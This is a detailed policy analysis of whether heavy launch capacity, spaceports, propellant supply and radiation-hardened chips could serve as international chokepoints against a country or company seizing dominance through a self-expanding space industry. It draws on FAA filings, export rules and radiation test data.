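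Europe made eight orbital launches in 2025 and India made five. Europe, India and Japan have no rocket of Starship's class in development. More than a dozen European companies have announced launchers, but these are for small satellites, and only a few of the roughly 30 such projects worldwide have reached orbit. European rockets have carried a total of 1,565 tonnes in six decades, less than SpaceX carried in the first ten and a half months of 2026.

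Forethought concluded in May 2026 that SpaceX's closest competitors were three to five years behind on key milestones. That looks too short for a fully reusable rocket of Starship's size. Starship first flew in April 2023, and SpaceX caught its upper stage three and a half years later. If the Long March 9 flies in 2030 and its builders learn just as fast, they would recover an upper stage in 2033, seven years after SpaceX. If it flies in 2033, the gap would be ten years. Competitors have also been slow to match SpaceX on boosters. SpaceX first landed one in 2015, ten years before Blue Origin and eleven before CASC.

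A rival could catch up with Falcon much sooner, however. SpaceX, with nobody to imitate, took ten years to get from its first landing to launching 2,330 tonnes a year. If CASC does it in half the time, it will reach that rate by 2031. Three to five years is a fair estimate of the gap between a rival and Falcon, and matching Falcon would be enough to launch a fairly large seed. Forethought's timeline also assumes no transformative AI. Very capable AI engineers would shorten everyone's development times, but it's hard to say whether the leader or the followers would benefit more.

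Positions in this industry have changed quickly before. The Soviet Union launched 108 rockets in 1982, while Russia launched 17 in 2025. SpaceX carried 121 tonnes in 2019 and 19 times as much in 2025.

### The 99% estimate

Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson have suggested, on Forethought's November 2026 podcast, that SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once Starship is flying. If Starship made 1,000 flights a year with 150 tonnes on each, for example, it would carry 150,000 tonnes. For that to be 99% of the world total, everyone else could carry no more than about 1,500 tonnes (150,000 ÷ 99).

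The rest of the world is well below that now. All the rockets not built by SpaceX carried a total of 537 tonnes in 2025, and some of those rockets were American. If foreign launchers stayed at that level, about 350 Starship flights a year would be enough for 99%. So the estimate is reasonable for the first year or two after Starship starts flying frequently.

A modest response from rivals would undo it. To get from 537 tonnes to 1,500, they would need seven flights a year of a 150-tonne rocket, or 22 of a 45-tonne one. The rockets wouldn't need to be reusable. A Chinese equivalent of today's Falcon fleet would break the limit on its own. The table gives the American share for different levels of effort on both sides. It leaves out Falcon and other American rockets, which would matter only in the top row.

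| Starship flights a year | Others carry 600 t | Others carry 1,500 t | Others carry 15,000 t | Others carry 75,000 t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96% | 91% | 50% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 99% | 91% | 67% |
| 10,000 | 99.96% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

A rival with a dozen reusable ships could easily carry 15,000 tonnes, which takes 100 flights at 150 tonnes each. So once a second country has fully reusable rockets, a 99% share requires something like Musk's 10,000 flights. It also requires enough cargo, because launch capacity that nobody pays for may never be built. Nobody currently has 150,000 tonnes a year of anything to put in orbit, and the only plans on that scale are for enormous constellations, such as the million satellites carrying AI chips that SpaceX wants to launch. The OECD warns that companies often file such plans to reserve radio frequencies or signal ambition, and that the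 technology is largely unproven at that size.

The share of tonnage is also a poor guide to whether anyone else can take part. A country carrying 15,000 tonnes a year has only 9% of the total in the middle row, yet it launches five times as much as the whole world did in 2025. If industry in space doubles every year, as in the earlier example of a small seed, a party that starts with a ninety-ninth of the leader's tonnage is 6.6 doublings behind, or between six and seven years. With a 91% to 9% split, the lag is a little over three years. Either lag could be decisive if the race is winner-takes-all. But rivals with a few dozen heavy flights a year would still be in the race, and whether those flights are enough depends on how many launches a seed needs.

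### Launch as a chokepoint

Launch does well on most of the tests that apply to AI chips. A heavy rocket launch is about as visible as any industrial activity, and McDowell's catalogue lists every attempt to reach orbit since 1957. Few organisations make such rockets, and the experience of Blue Origin and CASC suggests that copying them takes around a decade. Launch is also excludable, because a rocket can't carry two full loads at once and its operator can refuse any customer.

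Heavy launch capacity is hard to measure precisely. BryceTech and Jonathan McDowell agree on the number of launches in 2025 to within about 1%, but the total mass listed on McDowell's site, Jonathan's Space Pages, is 3,194 tonnes, nearly a fifth more than BryceTech's estimate of 2,712. McDowell advises caution with the payload figures in his catalogue. An agreement that capped tonnes to orbit would therefore need inspectors to weigh cargo. A cap on flights of each type of rocket would be simpler to check, though a launcher could partly evade it by loading each flight more heavily.

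Withholding parts is useful only while a project is still building its fleet, because finished reusable ships can keep flying without new supplies. Forethought's slower scenario has a fleet of 18 ships. If each ship could fly 25 times, and someone cut off the supply of new ships on the day the fleet was complete, it could still make 450 flights and deliver 67,500 tonnes over the next five months, more than 20 times what the world launched in 2025. If each ship could fly 100 times, the fleet would last 20 months and deliver 270,000 tonnes.

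The more serious weakness is that the United States, the country best placed to attempt a seizure, has four-fifths of the world's launch capacity, and the company that flies those rockets also owns a frontier AI developer, xAI. If the United States refused to launch for others, it could stop Europe, Japan or India from building anything large in space for years, but none of them is likely to attempt a seizure. A refusal would have little effect on China, which already launches its own cargo on its own rockets. China's shortage of heavy rockets slows it down, but in the terms used earlier this is a bottleneck rather than a chokepoint, because no one can tighten or relax it.

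Nobody outside the United States can deny SpaceX access to launch. The US government can, by refusing launch licences, but if it and SpaceX are partners, other countries would have to look for something else Starship needs that they supply.

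## Spaceports and propellant

Every Starship flight needs a launch pad and several thousand tonnes of propellant. All of Starship's pads are in the United States and its methane comes from American gas, so foreign countries supply neither. Both are still worth examining because a government can close a pad within hours and any rival trying to keep up will need its own pads and propellant.

### Where a super-heavy rocket can fly from

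About 30 sites on land have launched something into orbit since 1957, and several, such as Hammaguir in Algeria, closed long ago. Far fewer can launch a super-heavy rocket, usually defined as one that lifts more than 50 tonnes to low orbit. The United States has Kennedy Space Center in Florida and SpaceX's Starbase at Boca Chica, Texas. China has been equipping Wenchang, on the island of Hainan, for its Moon rocket, the Long March 10. Baikonur in Kazakhstan launched the Soviet Energia in 1987 and 1988 but has launched nothing of that size since.

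Ordinary launches are concentrated too. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, reports in *Siting New Spaceports and Use of Priority Airspace* (2026) that three federal sites (Cape Canaveral, Kennedy and Vandenberg in California) handle 83% of American launches. It describes these sites as strained. A fourth, Wallops in Virginia, has only four pads and no room for heavy rockets.

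The FAA says the basic requirements for a site have not changed since the 1950s. A rocket should fly over open water and cross as little foreign territory as possible, and the site needs roads and utilities. Being near the equator also helps, because the Earth's rotation gives the rocket an initial eastward speed of 465 × cos(latitude) metres per second. That is 463 m/s at Kourou in French Guiana, 418 at Starbase and 323 at Baikonur. Since a rocket must reach about 7,800 m/s to stay in low orbit, being far from the equator is a handicap but doesn't rule a site out.

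The directions in which a rocket can safely fly are more restrictive. They determine the orbit's inclination, its tilt relative to the equator:

cos(inclination) = cos(latitude) × sin(launch direction)

For Starbase, at 26° north, the FAA's *Notice of Intent to Prepare a Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement* (2026) considers launch directions from 40° to 115° clockwise from north, which give orbital inclinations between 26° and 55°. Those inclinations suit a seed bound for the Moon or the asteroids. Reaching a polar orbit would take another launch site or a turn in flight that uses a lot of extra propellant.

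A very large rocket also needs empty land around it. Starship launches can produce up to 140 decibels within eight miles of the pad, according to Space Insider's *FAA Clears SpaceX to Ramp Up Launches from Texas*. American safety rules allow an expected 0.0001 casualties per operation, or one member of the public hurt or killed per 10,000 operations. That is tolerable at today's flight rates, but SpaceX wants to fly 10,000 times a year, which at that limit would mean an expected one casualty a year.

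These requirements give a few foreign governments some leverage. Russia rents Baikonur from Kazakhstan under a lease that runs to 2050, so Kazakhstan could in principle close it. Countries near a launch site have less leverage. The FAA's hazard area for Starship's ninth flight covered airspace over parts of the Bahamas and the Turks and Caicos Islands, according to the agency's *SpaceX Starship Super Heavy Project at the Boca Chica Launch Site*. A ship returning to Texas from the west also has to descend over Mexico, whose government threatened legal action over Starship debris in 2025. Mexico could make those landings diplomatically awkward, but it can't physically prevent them without force, and SpaceX could land the ships elsewhere.

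### Building another one

SpaceX broke ground at Boca Chica in September 2014 (Area Development, *SpaceX Starts Construction On Its Boca Chica Beach, Texas, Commercial Launch Facility*), and the first full Starship lifted off from there eight and a half years later. Much of the delay came from SpaceX changing which rocket the site was for, so it is a poor guide to how long a determined builder would need. China built a commercial launch site for medium-sized rockets on Hainan in under two and a half years, from July 2022 to November 2024.

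SpaceX's newest project falls between the two. In August 2026 the company announced a $100 billion spaceport on the Louisiana coast, with ten pads and room for thousands of launches a year. Axios' *SpaceX comes to Louisiana with $100B new Starbase* (2026) dates the first phone call with state officials to 5 February 2026. Construction should begin in 2027 and the first launch could come as soon as 2029, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *SpaceX Launches New Era of Commercial Spaceflight with $100 Billion Louisiana Campus*. If SpaceX keeps to this schedule, the first launch will come three to four years after the first call.

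Local opposition can stop a site. Camden County in Georgia spent years planning a spaceport and obtained a federal licence for it, but gave up after residents pushed back in 2022. SpaceX's Louisiana site covers 195 square miles of coastal marsh, and residents and conservation groups have raised similar objections, as TechSpot's *SpaceX will build a $100 billion Starbase in Louisiana* (2026) describes. However, the state government firmly supports SpaceX and has offered it tax rebates.

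Launching from the sea avoids most of the neighbours. Between 1999 and 2014, the company Sea Launch flew 36 rockets from a converted oil platform, mostly from the equator in the Pacific, and China has launched small rockets from ships since 2019. Nobody has launched a rocket near Starship's size from the sea. Starship's propellant alone weighs almost ten times as much as Sea Launch's fully fuelled rocket. SpaceX bought two oil rigs in 2020 for this purpose but sold them without launching from either.

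An American company launching from a sea platform would still need a US launch licence, because the licensing law also covers launches by US citizens abroad. Platforms would be more useful to a country that has money and rockets but no empty coastline. They would ease the shortage of launch sites somewhat, but ships would have to bring out thousands of tonnes of propellant for each flight.

### The cap on American flights

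In May 2026 Forethought reported that site approvals capped Starship at 145 launches a year. The cap comes from environmental law. Before the FAA licenses launches at a site, it studies the environmental effects of a stated maximum number of flights a year. If it approves that number, the operator can fly up to it without a new review for each launch, but raising it requires another review. One FAA licence can cover several sites and versions of a rocket, so each flight needs little paperwork.

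| Site | Starship launches approved per year | Launches SpaceX has proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Starbase, Texas | 25 | 100, then 456 |
| Launch Complex 39A, Florida | 44 | no change |
| Space Launch Complex 37, Florida | 76 | no change |
| Total | 145 | 576 |
| Starbase Louisiana | none yet | thousands |

(NASASpaceflight's *FAA advances approval for up to 44 Starship launches from 39A* (2026) gives the approved total as 146, but the three caps add up to 145.)

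SpaceX had flown Starship four times in 2026 by mid-November, using less than 3% of this allowance. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, said in May that "I don't think today we're the limiting factor", according to Reuters' *Spacex aims for 10,000 annual launches within five years, FAA says* (2026). He also said officials would want to see better reliability before approving 10,000 launches a year.

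Even if the cap did bind, it would be too high to prevent a seizure. At 150 tonnes a flight, 145 flights would carry 21,750 tonnes to low orbit, about eight times what the world launched in 2025. If each cargo ship needed ten tankers to go beyond low orbit, SpaceX could still send 13 cargo ships carrying a total of about 2,000 tonnes of machinery to the Moon or the asteroids every year. The cap would slow the building of an enormous satellite constellation much more than it would slow a seed.

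The US government has been trying to remove the cap. The White House's August executive order, *Enabling Competition in the Commercial Space Industry* (2025), required the Transportation Department to "eliminate or expedite" its environmental reviews of launches and to reconsider its licensing rules. It also required officials to look into whether coastal states were using their powers to hold up spaceports. The December order, *Ensuring American Space Superiority* (2025), made it policy to increase the number of launches through new facilities and reforms.

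Neither order by itself changed the number of launches allowed at any site. The FAA approved the 44 launches from Complex 39A on 29 January 2026, after both orders, but Florida Media Now's *SpaceX Starship Approved To Launch From Kennedy Space Center* (2026) dates the start of the review to May 2024. The review therefore took 20 months, even though Falcons already launched from that pad.

In July 2026 the FAA went further and proposed to waive requirements of 13 federal laws for certain space licences, including the Endangered Species Act and the National Environmental Policy Act, the source of the caps. In August the White House ordered officials to find sites for new spaceports within 180 days, in *The National Space Transportation Policy* (2026). In October the FAA began reviewing SpaceX's request for 456 launches a year from Texas. It is taking comments until 7 December, according to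 Jspace News' *FAA extends Starbase comments on SpaceX Starship plan* (2026). If this review takes as long as the one for Complex 39A, the FAA will decide in mid-2028.

The proposed waiver matters more than the number of flights because environmental law is the part of launch licensing that people outside the federal government can use. A state or conservation group can challenge a careless environmental review in court, but it has no say in whether a launch serves American foreign policy. Under the proposal, the FAA would keep only the requirements needed to protect public health and safety, property, national security and foreign policy. Everyone outside the federal government would lose most of their ability to delay a launch, though the government could still refuse one. California has already objected to the waiver in its Attorney General's *Houston, We Have a Problem* (2026).

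Other governments would also lose some warning, because an environmental review helps them notice a project sooner. Satellite images can show a launch pad under construction, but an application shows how often its owner plans to launch from it. SpaceX's application to fly Starship 456 times a year, for example, is a public document, filed when the rocket had never flown more than five times in a year.

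### Methane and oxygen

Forethought puts one Starship load at about 4,500 tonnes of liquid methane and liquid oxygen, which costs roughly $900,000, or $200 a tonne. Payload's *SpaceX inches closer to increasing Starship launches* reports a rise in propellant per launch from 5,200 tonnes in the original design to 6,750 in the upgraded one. The engines use about 3.6 tonnes of oxygen for each tonne of methane. The ranges below apply that ratio to 1,000 flights a year, from Forethought's figure to Payload's higher one.

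| | One flight | 1,000 flights a year | World output per year | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methane | 980–1,470 t | 1.0–1.5 million t | about 2.8 billion t of natural gas | 0.035–0.05% |
| Oxygen | 3,520–5,280 t | 3.5–5.3 million t | at least 100 million t | at most 3.5–5% |

Rockets use too small a share of the world's natural gas and oxygen for anyone to stop a space programme by cornering the supply of either. Even 10,000 flights a year would use only about half a percent of the world's gas. They would also use about 33 to 50 million tonnes of oxygen, which would require many new plants but no raw material except air.

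Getting the propellant to the pad as a very cold liquid is harder. A road tanker carries about 20 tonnes, so one flight needs 225 truckloads, and 1,000 flights a year would need more than 600 a day. Large spaceports therefore need to make propellant on site. A plant supplying the oxygen for 1,000 flights a year would have to produce nearly 10,000 tonnes a day, about twice the output of the largest single air-separation units. At around 500 kilowatt-hours a tonne, it would draw about 200 megawatts, as much as a large data centre.

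These plants make a better chokepoint than the gas they use, because they are large and fixed in place, and inspectors can meter their output. A spaceport's tanks hold enough propellant for a few flights at most, so shutting down a plant would disrupt launches within days, whereas a fleet of reusable rockets takes months or years to wear out. Replacing the plant would take a couple of years, though the operator could keep flying on a reduced schedule by bringing in supplies by truck or ship. One large gas carrier holds about 75,000 tonnes of liquefied natural gas, enough methane for more than 50 flights.

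The difficulty is again who controls the supply. *Starbase Louisiana* (Dinner, 2026) quotes SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, describing the Louisiana site as "a self-sustaining spaceport" with its own propellant production and power. Local gas fields would supply the fuel, so SpaceX would depend on no outside company for propellant, and only American authorities could shut the plant. Foreign firms such as Linde and Air Liquide build many of the world's air-separation plants, but so does the American company Air Products, and China has its own manufacturers. Outsiders could delay the construction of a propellant plant a little, but they could do almost nothing once it was finished, because these plants run for decades.

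### Scarcer propellants

Some propellants come from very few suppliers. Ammonium perchlorate, the salt that supplies the oxygen in most solid rocket fuel, makes up about 70% of the fuel's weight. The United States has long depended on one commercial producer, American Pacific in Utah. It used to have two producers, both near Las Vegas, until one's plant exploded in 1988. Several companies have been working on new capacity, mainly because the armed forces want more missiles.

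A shortage of ammonium perchlorate would ground NASA's Space Launch System and hurt the European Ariane 6 and other rockets that use solid boosters. It would not affect Starship, Falcon or New Glenn, which burn only liquid propellant. The large Long March rockets that China is developing also use liquid propellant. Restricting ammonium perchlorate would therefore mostly affect rockets that nobody would choose for a seizure.

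Electric thrusters use much less propellant than chemical engines, because they throw it out much faster. The share of a spacecraft's starting mass that has to be propellant is

1 − e^(−Δ*v*/*u*)

where Δ*v* is the required change of speed and *u* is the speed of the exhaust. With an exhaust speed of 25 km/s, a 100-tonne spacecraft needs 18 tonnes of propellant to change its speed by 5 km/s. The traditional choice is xenon, a gas that makes up less than one part in ten million of the air. Producers collect it as a by-product at large air-separation plants, many of them attached to steelworks, and world output is somewhere between 50 and 100 tonnes a year. Three to six such journeys would use it all.

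Russia and Ukraine were major suppliers of xenon and krypton, and prices jumped when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. SpaceX was already moving away from both gases. Its first Starlink satellites used krypton, which was cheaper and more common than xenon. In February 2023, less than four years after launching the first large batch of Starlinks, the company began launching satellites with argon thrusters. Argon makes up almost 1% of the air, and industry produces roughly 700,000 tonnes of it a year. SpaceX switched to save money; no one had cut off its krypton supply. Anyone who controlled the xenon supply today could inconvenience some satellite makers but would have no leverage over SpaceX, the most important one.

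Enriched uranium is the hardest of these materials to obtain. In a nuclear thermal rocket, a reactor heats hydrogen and expels it about twice as fast as a good chemical engine expels its exhaust. A reactor can also power electric thrusters far from the Sun. Recent designs use uranium enriched to just under 20%, which very few plants produce. Russia has been the main commercial supplier, and American production had reached only about a tonne by 2025. International inspectors already track the material, and governments are used to refusing to sell it.

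However, a seed could do without nuclear propulsion. No nuclear thermal rocket has flown, and the United States cancelled its most advanced project, DRACO, in 2025. Chemical engines and solar-powered thrusters are good enough for the Moon and the nearer asteroids. The countries most able to attempt a seizure also have enrichment plants or old weapons material. Controls on uranium would therefore mainly constrain a private company acting without its government, or a project heading for the outer planets.

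### Propellant that is already in space

All these controls work at or before the pad, so a project could get around some of them by keeping propellant in orbit. The exhaust from a methane-oxygen engine leaves at about 3.7 km/s, and reaching one of the easier asteroids from low orbit takes a speed change of around 4.5 km/s. By the formula above, 70% of the departing mass has to be propellant. A 100-tonne ship with 150 tonnes of cargo would need nearly 600 tonnes of it, or four tanker flights at 150 tonnes each. A Moon landing and return would take more propellant.

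An orbital depot is a tank that collects these deliveries and fills departing ships. No one on the ground can block access to the propellant it holds. If other governments persuaded the United States to close its pads, a depot holding 1,500 tonnes could still fuel two ships like this one, provided they were already in orbit with their cargo on board. The depot would lose some propellant to evaporation unless it had good insulation and active cooling.

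The company that ran the only large propellant depot could refuse to fill a rival's ship, and its home government could order it to refuse. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction over it. SpaceX is the most likely builder, so a depot would add to American control rather than balance it.

Spacecraft have refuelled space stations since 1978, but with propellants that are liquid at ordinary temperatures. Methane and oxygen must be kept below about −160°C and −180°C respectively to stay liquid, and in weightlessness they drift around the tank instead of settling over the outlet. In March 2024 SpaceX moved liquid oxygen between two tanks inside one Starship. It still has to master transferring propellant between two ships reliably and repeatedly. NASA's plan to land astronauts on the Moon in 2028 depends on a Starship that refuels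 in orbit, which gives SpaceX a strong reason to hurry.

Making propellant in space would weaken the ground controls much more. Craters near the Moon's poles hold ice, and in 2009 a NASA probe found about 5.6% water by mass in the debris from one of them. An electric current splits water into hydrogen and oxygen, both good propellants. A thousand tonnes of water yields 111 tonnes of hydrogen and 889 of oxygen. Hydrogen engines typically burn six tonnes of oxygen with each tonne of hydrogen, so this makes about 780 tonnes of propellant, with 220 tonnes of oxygen left over. Splitting that much water in a year would take around 640 kilowatts of continuous power, not counting the energy to dig up the ice, melt it and chill the products.

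Starship burns methane, which contains carbon, and the Moon has little carbon. But oxygen is 78% of Starship's propellant by mass, and it is available from ordinary lunar rock as well as from ice. A lunar oxygen plant could replace more than three-quarters of the propellant that tankers would otherwise bring up from Earth. The methane would still have to go through a launch pad on Earth, but on far fewer flights. Some asteroids contain both water and carbon, and could in principle supply both the oxygen and the methane.

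Nobody is close to making propellant off Earth on a useful scale. NASA sent a drill to the Moon's south polar region in March 2025, but the lander tipped over and the drill never dug into the ground. NASA's ice-hunting rover, VIPER, was due to follow in late 2027. The nearest thing to propellant anyone has made on another world is oxygen. An instrument on NASA's Perseverance rover produced 122 grams of it from the Martian atmosphere between 2021 and 2023, about one 30-millionth of what a single Starship flight uses.

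## Radiation-hardened chips

Perseverance, the rover that made oxygen on Mars, runs on a RAD750, a radiation-hardened version of the processor in Apple's first iMac of 1998. Ingenuity, the small helicopter it carried, used a Qualcomm smartphone processor that was far faster and cheaper. NASA planned five flights for Ingenuity, but it made 72 over nearly three years before its rotors broke.

A *radiation-hardened chip* is designed or manufactured to keep working under the radiation found in space. These chips look promising as a chokepoint because few companies make them and governments already restrict their export, but withholding them would achieve little if a space industry could run on chips that aren't radiation-hardened, like the main processor in the Mars helicopter Ingenuity.

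### Two kinds of damage

Radiation passing through a chip knocks electrons loose in its insulating layers. Some of the positive charge left behind stays trapped, and as it builds up, it changes the voltage at which the transistors switch. The chip draws more and more current and eventually fails. Engineers call the accumulated exposure the *total ionising dose* and measure it in rads (one rad is a hundredth of a joule absorbed per kilogram) or krads (thousands of rads).

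A single particle can also disrupt a chip instantly by leaving a trail of charge through a transistor. Usually the charge just flips a stored bit, which is called an *upset*. An upset does no lasting damage but may produce a wrong answer. *Latch-up* is worse, because the charge creates a short circuit that can burn out the chip unless something cuts the power.

Radiation upsets are most dangerous when they don't cause a crash. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (2026) describes a test in which an unprotected AI chip classified pictures under a proton beam. At one point the chip chose the same category 39 times in a row, without slowing down, although none of the test pictures belonged in that category. A mining robot with the same fault might keep digging in the wrong place.

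### How hardening works

Some protection comes from the manufacturing process. Many hardened chips have their transistors on a thin film of silicon over an insulator, so a passing particle leaves less charge in each one and the usual path for latch-up doesn't exist. Circuit design also helps, for example by spreading each bit over several transistors so that a hit on one cannot flip it.

Another method is to build three copies of a circuit and let them vote. If each copy is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability

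3*p*² − 2*p*³

With *p* at one in a thousand, the vote is wrong about three times in a million. Cummings (2023) tested a particle-detector chip whose designers had tripled its settings registers this way and added counters to record the corrections. Memory can use less redundancy, because eight check bits for every 64 bits of data are enough to correct any single error.

Shielding stops most electrons and slow protons, but cosmic rays pass through it. Forethought estimates that a 20 mm thick shield around a satellite carrying about $9 million worth of chips would cost about $200,000 to launch at $500 per kg.

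Voting and shielding don't require a special chip factory, since anyone can buy three ordinary processors and put them in a metal box. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends combining several such defences, including error-correcting memory, duplicate runs of critical calculations, saved checkpoints and checks that the output makes sense. A project that lost its supply of hardened chips would use the same methods.

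### The makers

Most hardened chips are made with old manufacturing processes. Chip makers label each process with a length in nanometres (nm), and newer processes have smaller numbers. The latest AI chips use processes labelled about 3 nm.

| | Main makers | Typical processes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | BAE Systems, Honeywell, Microchip, AMD | 45–250 nm; 7 nm for AMD's newest |
| Europe | STMicroelectronics, NanoXplore, Frontgrade Gaisler | 28–65 nm |
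| China | Institutes of the state groups CASC and CETC; Loongson | about 65–180 nm |
| Russia | NIISI, Mikron | 250–500 nm |

BAE's RAD750 runs at up to 200 MHz and survives at least 200 krad of radiation. A computer board of this kind cost around $200,000 in the early 2000s, and only about 150 RAD750s were in use on spacecraft by 2010. Market estimates put sales of hardened electronics at roughly $1.5–2 billion a year, compared with more than $600 billion for chips in general.

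Much of the price of a hardened chip covers testing and keeping old designs available. AMD tests its space-grade chips with protons, heavy ions and gamma rays, and supports them for decades-long missions. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) concludes that hardened chips are too expensive and too many generations behind for AI in orbit.

Countries have taken years to replace these chips, but they have managed it. Russia's GLONASS navigation satellites relied heavily on imported electronics when the United States restricted supplies in 2014. The first satellite of a redesigned model, GLONASS-K2, launched in August 2023. China began putting its own Loongson processors in its BeiDou navigation satellites in 2015.

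### What the export rules cover

The US Commerce Department controls exports of hardened chips through two entries on its control list. Entry 3A001 covers chips designed or rated to survive a total dose of 500 krad, or an intense burst of radiation or neutrons. This entry follows a list agreed by the 42 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which include Russia but not China. Entry 9A515 covers spacecraft parts, including chips rated for as little as 100 krad if they also resist destructive strikes by heavy ions.

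The United States generally refuses licences for 9A515 items to countries under its arms embargo, including China and Russia. The same policy applies to foreign satellites that contain even one such chip. Other countries must therefore choose between using American hardened chips and being able to launch on Chinese rockets.

These thresholds are far above what a satellite in low orbit needs. The tests for bursts and neutrons reflect the effects of nuclear weapons. A well-shielded satellite at 550 km absorbs about 0.75 krad in five years, less than a hundredth of the lowest limit. A chip can therefore be good enough for low orbit and still fall outside these rules, although the most powerful AI chips come under separate controls.

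The rules also depend on what a chip's maker designed or rated it for, which may be less than it can survive. *High-Speed Semi-FE Readout Module for ATLAS MDT at HL-LHC* (2026) reports that an off-the-shelf programmable chip, tested for use in a particle detector, failed only after about 626 krad, above the 500 krad line. The physicists had to shield the voltage regulators beside it to reach that dose, so a board made of ordinary parts may fail long before its main chip does.

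Hardened chips are also easy to smuggle, unlike heavy rockets. Peter Zuccarelli, a Texas businessman, pleaded guilty in 2017 to conspiring to send hardened chips to China and Russia. He had received about $1.5 million to buy them and shipped them under false descriptions.

### Ordinary chips in low orbit

The best public evidence on how modern AI chips tolerate radiation comes from Google, which hopes to put data centres in orbit. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which Google's Trillium TPU, an AI chip, ran memory tests and a working AI model in a 67 MeV proton beam. The expected dose in orbit behind 10 mm of aluminium was about 150 rad a year, or 750 rad over a five-year mission.

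The chip's memory began to behave irregularly at 2 krad, almost three times the mission dose. Everything else kept working up to 15 krad, twenty times the mission dose, where the test stopped. Only one chip received that dose, so the result provides little evidence of how much individual chips vary.

Accumulated damage therefore looks manageable in low orbit, but upsets need more attention. The table converts the measured rates into errors per year in orbit.

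| Fault | Average dose per fault | At 150 rad a year |
|---|---|---|
| Silent error in the AI chip | 17 rad | 9 a year |
| Memory error that the check bits cannot correct | 44 rad | 3 a year |
| Crash of the AI chip | 5,000 rad | one in 33 years |
| Crash caused by the host computer's processor | 450 rad | one in 3 years |
| Crash caused by the host computer's memory | 400 rad | one in under 3 years |

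A chip that answers one query per second and makes nine silent errors a year gives about one wrong answer in 3.5 million, which a chatbot could tolerate. At the same error rate, a cluster of 10,000 chips training a single model would have a silent error every six minutes. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say the effect on training needs more study.

Forethought estimates 0.01 to 0.1 uncorrectable memory errors per chip per year. It also cites a Google measurement of one uncorrectable error per 10 million answers, or about three a year at one answer per second, which is at least 30 times Forethought's estimate. The measured rate is safer to plan with, and it is still low enough that software can handle the errors by detecting them and repeating the work.

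Other tests have had broadly similar results. NASA has exposed Nvidia graphics chips to 6 krad without permanent failures, according to Forethought. *Space AI* (2025) describes a smaller Nvidia computer, the Jetson Nano, that kept running under moderate doses but performed noticeably worse. Power can be a bigger obstacle than radiation. Graphics chips often draw more than a spacecraft can spare (NASA, 2024).

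Storage is less reassuring. *Learning in Orbit* (2026) reports a proton test of seven commercial solid-state drives from three makers. One drive failed permanently, and others stopped working until someone switched the attached computer off and on again. Western Digital's drives had a tenth as many of these interruptions as the other drives. A builder can therefore get a lot of protection just by testing several products and choosing the best.

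SpaceX has gone furthest in using ordinary parts. Its engineers said in 2020 that each batch of 60 Starlink satellites carried more than 4,000 computers running Linux, or about 67 per satellite. Radiation-hardened computers at $200,000 each would have cost over $13 million per satellite, many times what SpaceX spends on an entire satellite.

*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* says that Starlink also uses hardened versions of two chips, a microcontroller from STMicroelectronics and AMD's programmable Versal. Both companies also sell chips from the same families to ordinary industrial customers. This makes the hardened versions much less specialised than a RAD750, and makes it harder to distinguish a hardened chip from a commercial one that happens to tolerate radiation.

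Nvidia is adapting its AI chips for space. In March 2026 it announced the Space-1 Vera Rubin Module for orbital data centres, but gave no radiation figures and said only that the module would be available "at a later date" (Nvidia, 2026). On 1 December it announced Kyber Galaxy, a rack of AI chips designed with SpaceX. *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026) lists "single-event upset recovery" among the rack's features, which suggests that the rack relies partly on recovering from upsets rather than preventing them all.

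### Higher orbits, the Moon and the asteroids

A seed would have to work well beyond the orbits where Starlink flies. The next table compares radiation doses in several places with the two doses from Google's test. The figures for low orbits are Forethought's and assume 10 mm of aluminium shielding. The figure for the Van Allen belts, two zones of particles trapped by Earth's magnetic field, is a rough estimate for the same shielding. The lunar figure comes from an instrument on China's Chang'e 4 lander.

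| Place | Dose per year | Time to reach 2 krad | Time to reach 15 krad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 km | 50 rad | 40 years | 300 years |
| 550 km | 150 rad | 13 years | 100 years |
| 800 km | 1,000–2,000 rad | 1–2 years | 7.5–15 years |
| Worst part of the inner Van Allen belt | 50,000–100,000 rad | 1–2 weeks | 2–4 months |
| Moon's surface, without solar storms | 12 rad | 170 years | 1,250 years |

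Commercial AI chips are a poor choice for a long mission at 800 km or above, at least until the belts thin out. Hardened chips are much better there, since 200 krad would take a century or more to accumulate at 800 km. But a project could use a lower orbit instead. Spacecraft bound for the Moon or the asteroids must cross the belts, but a conventional rocket does so in hours. The Apollo astronauts absorbed about a rad or less over their whole trips. A ship with electric thrusters spirals outwards for months, and a month in the worst region would add 4 to 8 krad. Its chips could travel behind thicker shielding or separately on a faster ship.

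Radiation is milder on the Moon and the asteroids because they are outside Earth's radiation belts. The main threat there is a solar storm. A very large one might add several hundred rad behind 10 mm of aluminium, so a chip's total dose would probably stay below 2 krad even with two such storms in ten years. A storm would also cause a burst of upsets that could temporarily overwhelm error correction. Machines could shut down until the storm passed, or run on computers buried under half a metre of lunar soil, which would stop nearly all of the storm's particles.

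Heavy ions are a bigger uncertainty. Earth's magnetic field deflects many of them away from low orbits but offers no protection in deep space, and a single ion can cause latch-up in a chip that protons leave unharmed. Google's test used only protons, while NASA's tests of small AI chips from Intel and Google, described by Casey (2022), also used heavy ions. Anyone planning to run commercial chips on an asteroid would need to test each model with both. The few laboratories with suitable beams are heavily booked, but the United States and China both have such laboratories.

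Some destinations do require hardened parts. NASA's Europa Clipper, launched in 2024, will repeatedly pass through Jupiter's radiation belts and keeps its electronics in a thick metal vault. Months before launch, engineers discovered that some of its hardened transistors might fail at lower doses than their maker specified. But anyone launching a seed would have little reason to start near Jupiter, because the Moon and the nearer asteroids are easier to reach.

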